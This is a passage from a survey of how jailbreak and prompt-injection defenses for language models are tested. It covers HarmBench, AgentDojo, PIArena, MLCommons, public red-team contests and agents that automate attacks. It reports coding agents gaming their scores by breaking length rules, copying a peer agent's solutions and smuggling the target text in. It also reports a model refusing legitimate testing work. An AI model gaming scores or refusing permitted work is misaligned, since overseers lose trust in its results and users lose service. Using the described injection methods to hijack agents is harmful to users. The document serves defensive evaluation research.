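Nasr and colleagues could not rank the twelve defenses they broke, because the tests differed. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Companies choose their own threat models, judges and numbers of attempts. A shared testbed sets these conditions once for everyone, as Armory did for vision and speech.

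HarmBench, released in early 2024, is a shared testbed for jailbreaks. According to Niloy and Rahaman (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, it combines 510 harmful behaviors with 18 attack methods and covers 33 models and defenses. Classifiers trained for the purpose label each answer as harmful or harmless, so everyone who uses HarmBench can score answers with the same classifiers.

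Niloy and Rahaman give another example of how much a result can depend on the judge. Their first judge counted an answer as a successful attack unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. By this measure, the attack success rate on 250 prompts was 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. With a language model as judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. The first judge's list of phrases used straight apostrophes, while the newer model's answers often used curly ones, so the judge counted at least 49 refusals as successes. This added about 20 percentage points to the newer model's rate. Nobody had yet checked the second judge against human labels, so its figures are provisional.

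### AgentDojo

Testing an agent requires a place for it to act. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated workplaces with invented emails, bank transactions, bookings and messages. The agent works in them by calling tools that read or change the data. Each workplace has user tasks, which the agent should do, and injected tasks, which the attacker wants it to do. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injected task in the same workplace:

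| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injected tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Take a user who asks how many appointments they have on May 15, 2024, and wants a summary of the descriptions. The attacker wants the agent to email a security code for the user's Facebook account to an outside address. The test then runs as follows:

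1. AgentDojo places the attacker's text somewhere that an outsider could control and the agent will look, such as the description of a calendar entry. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the software knows where the agent will look.
2. The agent receives the request and calls the calendar tool, which returns the day's entries with the attacker's text among them.
3. The agent may simply answer the user. If the injection works, it also finds the code in the inbox and sends it.
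4. Two short programs check the outcome. One inspects the agent's answer and the state of the office before and after the run, to decide whether the agent did the user's task. The other checks whether the attacker got the code.

Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed programs for the checks because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. The other two scores are measured on pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met. An agent can fail the user's task without meeting the attacker's goal, and a single score would not distinguish these two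 kinds of failure.

A model's usefulness also affects how to read its security score. In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. A model can therefore get a good security score because it is less capable. GPT-4o, one of the two most capable models tested, did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of pairs when the injected text named the user and the model correctly. With either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%.

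Some defenses lowered the attack success rate substantially. One made the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text. An agent that had chosen only the calendar tool could not send an email, even if a calendar entry contained an instruction to send one. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. A classifier that looked for injections cut the rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, also helped. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that it would survive an adaptive attack, and it later did not.

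AgentDojo's designers built it so that researchers could add their own attacks, and said it was not meant to be a static benchmark, but many people ran only the attacks that came with it. The collection has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to Hofer and colleagues. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer testbed, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes outside text with instructions that the agent should follow. Without these legitimate instructions, a defense that strips every instruction from outside text would look better than it should.

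### PIArena

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed with a built-in adaptive attacker, which a team at Pennsylvania State University released in April 2026. The testbed has four kinds of interchangeable parts. A benchmark supplies a request, a document to read and an injected task. An attack turns the injected task into text and inserts it at the beginning, middle or end of the document. A defense takes the request and the altered document and returns a response, which may be a refusal to process the document. An evaluator scores usefulness and attack success. Anyone who writes a defense in this format can run it against all the attacks and data without further adaptation.

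The adaptive attacker is a language model that receives only the defended system's responses. It first rewrites the injected text in ten styles, with several versions of each, and stops if one works. Otherwise it keeps one version of each style and revises these over several rounds. It makes the text less conspicuous if the defense detected or removed it, and more commanding if the defended model ignored it. When the reason for the failure is unclear, the attacker tries to infer it from the system's response.

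Geng and colleagues tested eight defenses on 13 datasets for tasks such as question answering, summarizing and code completion. The attacks aimed to make the response include a phishing link, an advertisement, a false claim that the user's access had expired or a fake system error. Both the attacking model and the target model were small, with about 4 billion parameters. The table gives averages in percent. The fixed attack combines several well-known tricks.

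| Defense | Usefulness without attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72 | 99 |
| AttentionTracker | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4 | 86 |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 7 | 21 |
| Data Sentinel | 55 | 12 | 45 |
| DataFilter | 63 | 22 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22 | 79 |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 25 | 92 |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 58 | 92 |

PISanitizer stopped the fixed attack almost every time without reducing usefulness, which would make it the obvious choice if that were the only test. It did worse against the adaptive attacker than five of the other seven defenses. AttentionTracker blocked almost every attack, but only by rejecting most harmless documents too.

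The usefulness scores for long documents under the adaptive attack look wrong. They are exactly zero on all six sets of long documents for every defense with reported scores, even where the attack almost never succeeded, so the zeros probably stand for missing measurements. Under that attack, the average usefulness of SecAlign++ is 45% across all 13 sets but 83% without the six sets of long documents. The published average may therefore make SecAlign++ look like a worse defense than it is.

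The same defenses also ran on other testbeds, and the results depended heavily on the tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent and AgentDojo's standard attack, DataFilter raised the share of completed tasks from 52% to 68% on AgentDojo but cut it from 56% to 25% on AgentDyn. DataFilter removes suspected instructions from outside text, and it probably did worse on AgentDyn because some of the instructions there are legitimate. Someone who tested it only on AgentDojo would have concluded that it made agents both safer and more useful.

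Some attacks contain no instructions. When the injected text only stated a false answer to the user's question, it misled the undefended model 81% of the time. PIGuard did not change this rate, and SecAlign++ reduced it to 58%. A defense that looks for commands will find none in this text, and it can't determine which of two statements in a document is true.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons wanted a test that companies and regulators could use to compare products. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues, reported the consortium's first full results in October 2026. They tested eight models with public weights on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. Each model received every request in plain form and in versions transformed by known jailbreak techniques. They applied twelve attacks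 but dropped one from the analysis because the automated judge could not handle it.

The main measure is the resilience gap, the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. Over all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap in percentage points is

$$(100 - 11.08) - (100 - 18.65) = 88.92 - 81.35 = 7.57.$$

The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall average counts every model equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. The gap also varied by hazard and was largest for violent crime, where unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, although the first figure represents only 3 responses out of 192.

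Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps. For example, a model that responds unsafely to 12% of plain requests and 9% of attacked ones has a gap of 88 − 91, or −3. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data. The model may not have understood a disguised request, or may have recognized the disguise and refused because of it. The judge may also have missed harm in an oddly formatted response. The choice of requests could also have contributed, because the team kept only those that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of twelve models in a trial, which would tend to raise the rate of unsafe responses to plain requests.

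Whatever causes the negative gap, knowing jailbreaks can't leave attackers worse off, because they can always send the plain request. The gap can be negative because the benchmark averages over attacks, whereas robust accuracy counts a picture as lost if any attack succeeds. If eleven attacks each succeeded on 18.65% of requests, independently of one another, at least one would succeed on about 90% of requests. Real attacks overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would better reflect the risk from a determined attacker than the average does.

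The judge's errors are another source of doubt. On 859 responses that people had labeled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe responses that often across the whole benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, but it flagged only 11% to 19%. The labeled sample must have been harder to judge, so the judge's error rate on the full benchmark is unknown. Its errors alone could produce a gap of a few points.

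### Known attacks, kept secret

Maple and colleagues took their attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and tuned the settings on three models. One of those three was also among the eight models tested, which may have made it look less resistant than it is. Using known attacks lets MLCommons give every model the same test without creating new methods that criminals could use. But the researchers didn't adapt the attacks to individual models and tried each prompt only once, so the results measure resistance to someone who copies published techniques. DARPA's limit on GARD had the same effect.

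MLCommons also withholds the names of the attacks, the transformed prompts, the code and the judge's configuration. It says that publishing them would make misuse easier, especially against models with public weights, which nobody can patch centrally. It also says that developers could train their models to pass the test. The second reason seems stronger, because the attack techniques came largely from public sources. The secrecy is incomplete for now, since the untransformed requests come from a public practice set.

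Some of the results are hard to interpret because outsiders can't inspect the attacks. Attacks that encoded or garbled the request drew unsafe responses only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 36% for role-play. The lower rates may reflect good defenses, models too weak to decode the request, or faulty code of the kind that had affected Armory and popular attack libraries. The team says it could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Authorized auditors may see the evidence, and one member organization has reviewed the attack code, but a member's review is weaker than one by a critic with no stake in the result.

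### Beyond the success rate

In May 2026, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, criticized the field's reliance on attack success rate as a single measure. It reports that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone, though its own comparison table seems to show 18. In the survey's data, for example, an attack called LLM-Adaptive succeeded 97% of the time on Llama-3-8B and never on o1-mini, so any single success rate for it depends on which models the tester picked.

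The survey proposes a set of measures called the Security Cube. For attacks, it adds consistency between runs, success on other models, and the time and text an attack uses. For defenses, it measures protection, loss of usefulness, and extra computation. It scores judges by how far their judgments differ from people's and how much they cost to run.

The new measures have weaknesses of their own. An attack that always fails is perfectly consistent. Protection is the share of successful attacks that a defense removes,

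$$\frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the success rate without the defense and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. Like DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit, this can make a defense look excellent against a weak attack. A safety reminder added to Llama-3-8B's instructions scored 100% against Best-of-N, which had succeeded only 11% of the time. Against ReNeLLM, which had succeeded 66% of the time, it scored 79%. The lower score represents about 52 percentage points of protection and the perfect one only 11.

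### Public contests

Testbeds use programs to carry out attacks. Since late 2024, several organizations have also paid members of the public to attack systems, on a much larger scale than in the vision contests.

| Contest | Dates | Participants | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, LLMail-Inject | December 2024 to April 2025 | 839 | 461,640 | about 3,000 distinct emails |
| Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute | March to April 2025 | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 |
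| Gray Swan, indirect injections | Late 2025 | 464 | about 272,000 | 8,648 |

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to attack a simulated assistant that reads a user's email. Participants wrote an email that had to reach the assistant, get past the defenses and make the assistant send a message with exactly the required content. They knew how the defenses worked and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded. The organizers then strengthened the defenses, blocked close copies of earlier attacks and ran a second phase.

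About 29,000 distinct emails made the assistant send the message, but only about a tenth of them also evaded the defenses. Classifiers that scanned the text caught 60% to 68% of attacks. A language model used as a detector caught 99.4%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts against it. Abdelnabi and colleagues released all the data, and replaying the emails suggested that older tests can understate a model's vulnerability. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks but 32% of the time with these emails.

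*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the largest contest, which tested 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants could attack an agent by talking to it or by hiding instructions in material it read, and they shared $171,800 in prizes. An automated system judged the entries, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model broke its rules in every category of behavior tested. Hidden instructions worked 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation.

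The later Gray Swan contest tested only hidden instructions, in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating these as rates for real attacks. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. They also differed in skill and chose their own targets. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This finding is more informative than the success rates because it points to a weakness that many models share.

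### Repeatability, strength and cost

| | Fixed attacks | Built-in adaptive attacker | Public contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MLCommons | PIArena | Gray Swan |
| Repeatability | Same prompts every time | Same procedure, new prompts | Only the collected attacks can run again |
| Strength | Lowest | Depends on the attacking model | Usually highest |
| Cost | One response per prompt | Many responses, plus the attacking model | Prizes, staff and weeks of work |

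Repeating the prompts doesn't guarantee the same result, because a model may respond differently each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed. A test that runs each prompt once therefore needs many prompts to distinguish small differences from chance.

Stronger automated attacks can take far more computation. Xu and colleagues found that on Llama-3-8B, a simple template attack used about 900 tokens per goal and succeeded 57.5% of the time, while LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens and succeeded 97% of the time. In contests, the prize money per successful attack was low, at about $3 in the larger Gray Swan contest and $5 in the later one, which had a prize fund of $40,000. These figures exclude the organizers' work and the cost of running the models, and many participants earned little or nothing for their time.

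The methods can also be combined. Nasr and colleagues ran their contest on AgentDojo tasks, so people supplied the attacks and fixed programs checked the results. Gray Swan turned the attacks from both of its contests into test sets that it can run on new models. Such a set soon becomes too easy for newer models, so Gray Swan keeps repeating the later contest, with its sixth round in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is helping to pay for a three-week contest that tests agents as companies deploy them, so attackers will face both the model and the software around it.

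## 2025 to 2026: AI agents that attack defenses

Few people can work out why ordinary attacks fail on a defense and then build one that succeeds. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenged that conclusion with a program that searched combinations of known attack components. The program clearly beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defended models, finding 3.0% to 50.8% additional adversarial examples. But people still had to supply the components. An AI agent could in principle do more, because it can read a defense's code and write its own attack code.

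### A benchmark of published defenses

Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the 2020 study, joined three other researchers to build *AutoAdvExBench*, which measures how well agents break defenses for image classifiers. They began with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. They used software to narrow these to 1,652 that might describe a defense, then themselves picked out 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of work, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. They ended up with 46 papers and 51 implementations.

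Another 24 defenses come from Google's Self-Study course, the source of GARD's "test dummies". These are also published defenses, but Carlini and Kurakin rewrote them to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

The agent can use the paper, the code, a program that runs the defended model correctly, a limit on pixel changes and 1,000 pictures. It has to return altered versions of the pictures within the limit. The developers of the benchmark divided the work into four steps:

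1. Write a version of the defended model that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class.
2. Make this version differentiable, so that an attack has a gradient to follow.
3. Run FGSM, the one-step attack, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend it to an iterative attack such as PGD.

A program then runs the defense on the altered pictures. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the original pictures. Nobody has to judge the result, and the agent may use any method. Giving the agent the defense's paper didn't help and sometimes made it do worse, perhaps because it got stuck before the description could help.

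These are the shares of defenses that agents broke, with the last two rows from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published in July 2025:

| Agent | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The ensemble's results correspond to about 21 of the 24 exercises and 19 of the 51 research implementations.

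### Why research code was harder

An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through the first step on 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, in ordinary programming. Most of the other 20 involved the obfuscated gradients that people had learned to get around in 2018. In one case the agent replaced a missing gradient with one that summed the pixel values, which let the attack run but gave it no useful direction.

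No agent in the early tests broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35 defenses (31%), still well below its 54% on the exercises, so old libraries explain only part of the gap. Another reason may be that the few relevant lines in research code can be buried among a thousand others.

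The 37% is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 51 defenses a perfect attacker could break. AutoAttack cuts the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from about 87% to 44.04%. That is just over half the original accuracy, so the network remains unbroken by the benchmark's rule. If some of the 51 defenses are equally robust, the agents' success rate on breakable defenses is higher than 37%.

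In the early tests, the attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. At that price, it makes sense to try an agent on every new defense, even if the agent usually fails.

These scores are from models released in mid-2025 or earlier. The benchmark's public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no newer scores appear to be public. Current agents would very likely do better. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, each within two hours and with standard protections switched off. These results suggest that unfamiliar code is now less of an obstacle, but they are little evidence of whether agents can repair a misleading gradient.

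### Improving on 33 earlier attacks

In *Claudini*, a study presented at the ICML conference, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 33 published attacks on language models and a script that scored any new attack. The published attacks were all in working order, so the agents did not have to get old code running. An agent wrote an attack, ran it, read the score and tried again, often more than a hundred times. The attacks were white-box and searched for a string of tokens that would make a model produce a chosen text.

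Every attack had the same computing budget, so a new one couldn't win just by running longer. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $n$ tokens, one pass forward and one backward take roughly

$$2Nn + 4Nn = 6Nn$$

arithmetic operations. With 7 billion parameters and 40 tokens, that is about 1.7 trillion. The budget in one set of tests was $10^{17}$ operations, enough for about 60,000 such steps.

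There were two main targets. One was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model, which the attacks tried to jailbreak with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other was the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Panfilov and colleagues reported lower figures in an earlier version of the study:

| Target | Version of the study | Best earlier attack | Best attack by an agent |
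|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Earlier | at most 10% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | November 2026 | under 50% | 80% |
| MetaSecAlign | Earlier | 56% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | November 2026 | 82% | 100% |

The agents won in both versions, but on MetaSecAlign their lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 18. An ordinary tuning program had optimized the settings of the older attack that reached 82%. At least some of the apparent discovery may therefore be patient tuning, which few people had bothered to do. Panfilov and colleagues draw a similar lesson and ask anyone who proposes a new attack to compare it with well-tuned versions of the old ones.

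In a comparison on five smaller models, the agents' attacks had the best average score, but an older method did best on two of the five.

The agents had developed their attacks on unrelated models, using random target texts, and the attacks worked on MetaSecAlign without any change. That makes them strong general-purpose attacks, similar to Auto-PGD for images. But the agents never had to study MetaSecAlign's defense, so this experiment doesn't show that they can design an attack for a specific defense. The task was also narrow, because the attack had to make the model output the word "Hacked" across 50 ordinary instructions. The other experiment comes closer to adaptive testing, because the agents worked on GPT-OSS-Safeguard directly.

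Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithms among the results. The agents mostly combined known methods and adjusted their settings, though they added some new ways of escaping dead ends. The hand-built attacks of 2020 also used only known techniques, so the lack of new algorithms matters less than it might seem. Those attacks required a correct diagnosis of each defense, and *AutoAdvExBench* is the better test of that.

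Panfilov and colleagues conclude that new defenses should, at a minimum, be tested against attacks by research agents. They argue that claims that a defense is robust aren't credible if it can't survive these attacks. They also regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, because their setup only let an agent run complete attacks, while a human researcher would stop to examine partial results.

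### Scores that an agent can exploit

An agent guided by a score may raise it without improving the attack. In one run, Claude had run out of legitimate improvements after about 95 versions. It then began to exceed the permitted text length, search for lucky random starting points and reuse the best text from earlier runs. The training score rose sharply, but the gains disappeared on targets the agent hadn't worked on.

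GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. The attack text was longer than the target text the model had to produce, so the agent could put the target into the starting text. The rules allowed this, but it made the task trivial. The shortcut also worked on fresh targets, so testing on them did not catch it. The shortcut's average error on fresh targets was 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the best legitimate attack by Claude Opus 4.6. On MetaSecAlign, however, it did worse than the tuned older attacks. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison.

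In a third case, an agent found another agent running on the same computer, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

These failures are easier to catch in image attacks, where a program can check the size of every change and whether the label is wrong, than in attacks where another language model judges success. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours and succeeded 85% of the time, according to a judge model. If a judge is as unreliable as those in earlier jailbreak studies, an agent could spend much of its effort learning how to get failed attacks counted as successes.

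### A testbed with its own attacker

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, added an adaptive attacker to the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The attacker, a language model, keeps a ranked list of the injections it has tried. In each round it considers why the best ones scored as they did, guesses what kind of defense is present and writes a new injection. The testbed places this injection $x$ where several user requests will lead the agent to read it, and counts the successes:

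$$S(x) = \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's task in case } c\right].$$

If five requests make the agent read the same hotel review, and the injection in it works for three of them, the score is 3. The attacker sees only this score, whereas PIArena's attacker sees the defended system's responses.

PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, stopped every standard attack when GPT-4o-mini was the agent, but AutoDojo succeeded against it 28.0% of the time. Five defenses had kept the standard attack's success rate near zero on that model. AutoDojo sometimes got past four of them, but never past Progent, which checks tool calls against rules. This is somewhat better evidence for Progent than the earlier test by Narisetty and colleagues, which used a single handwritten template. However, AutoDojo's attacker isn't told which defense it faces, and the search attack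 on MELON succeeded more often when it had that information.

AutoDojo also revealed a scoring problem that a better attacker won't solve. Injections worked much more often when the user left the action open, for example by telling the agent to do whatever an email asks. It isn't always clear then which instructions go against the user's intent, so a program can record what the agent did but may have no sound basis for calling it a failure.

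A built-in attacker can also be too weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense of the same name, tested AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. AutoDojo did little better than the standard attacks, so the paper left it out of its reported adaptive tests. The paper discloses this and warns that the result applies only to that attack and model.

The formula for how much trust a surviving design deserves shows how little an agent's failure to break a defense tells us. Suppose 95% of new defenses are flawed and an agent breaks 37% of the flawed ones. If a defense survives the agent, the chance that it is flawed falls only from 95% to 92%:

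$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.63}{0.95 \times 0.63 + 0.05} \approx 0.92.$$

If 95% of defenses are flawed, a defense that survives an agent able to break 87% of flawed defenses still has a 71% chance of being flawed. The minimum test that Panfilov and colleagues propose is therefore useful mostly for rejecting defenses. A testbed could make survival more informative by first running its attacker on defenses with known flaws, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for ordinary attacks, and publishing how many it breaks.

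Defenders may also tune their work to whatever attacker the testbed includes. Nasr and colleagues warned against treating their own attacks as a target for defenses. An adaptive attacker is harder to tune against than a fixed list of attacks, but it still follows patterns, and AutoDojo's attacker chooses from a short list of strategies. Ma and colleagues let users add new attacks to the system, which should help if people keep adding them.

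### Attackers get the same tools

Real attackers can use these agents too. Panfilov and colleagues see limited potential for serious misuse of their results, because the attacks need the target's weights and are not much stronger than earlier ones. This is more reassuring for closed models than for those with public weights, where an attacker has the same access as the tester and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. AutoDojo's method doesn't need the weights, so anyone could do something similar if they can post text that an agent will read, pay for a strong language model, and see which injections work.

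Defenders have some advantages. They can run the attacking agent before release, with full access and as many attempts as their budget allows, while an outsider who fails repeatedly may attract attention. They can also automate the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used. But the agents aimed to raise scores on public benchmarks, so an attacker who adapts to the new training might undo much of the gain.

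Safety training can interfere with testing. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped build Dreadnode's agent, told Help Net Security that the model running it sometimes refused legitimate testing work as harmful. A company limited to approved models could therefore end up testing its defenses with a weaker attacker than it will face, since a criminal can switch to a model that doesn't refuse.
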